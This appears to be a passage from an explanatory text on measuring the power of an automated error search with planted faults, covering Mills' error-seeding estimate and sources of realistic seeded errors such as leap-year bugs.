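| Oracle | Python's calendar module, with a printed almanac for disputes |
| Result | No counterexample in either set |
| Power | The same search exposed 30 of 40 planted faults |
| False alarms | None on 40 correct functions |

Planted faults are errors that someone inserts on purpose, so that the true answer is known. The system must search for them with the same budget and instructions as in real use, without knowing which functions are faulty. Here the measured power is 75%, so finding no counterexample would lower a 5% chance of error to 1.3%. Because forty faults is a small sample, the true power could plausibly be between 59% and 87%, which would put the remaining chance of error between 0.7% and 2.1%. The correct functions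 are included to measure the false-alarm rate.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain, an idea that the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. If a search finds 4 real errors and 10 of 20 planted ones, it has probably found about half of the real errors too, so about 4 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

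It is difficult to plant errors that are as hard to find as real ones. Small random changes to a program are easy to produce but may be easier to spot than a real misunderstanding. Wrong programs written by models, like those of Konstantinou and colleagues, are more realistic, but their set was filtered for hard faults, so it probably understates the search's power against all faults. The worst choice is to let the system invent the planted errors. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year would never plant that fault, so its measured power would leave out the errors it can't recognize. A better source is the system's past answers that users or an independent reference later proved wrong.
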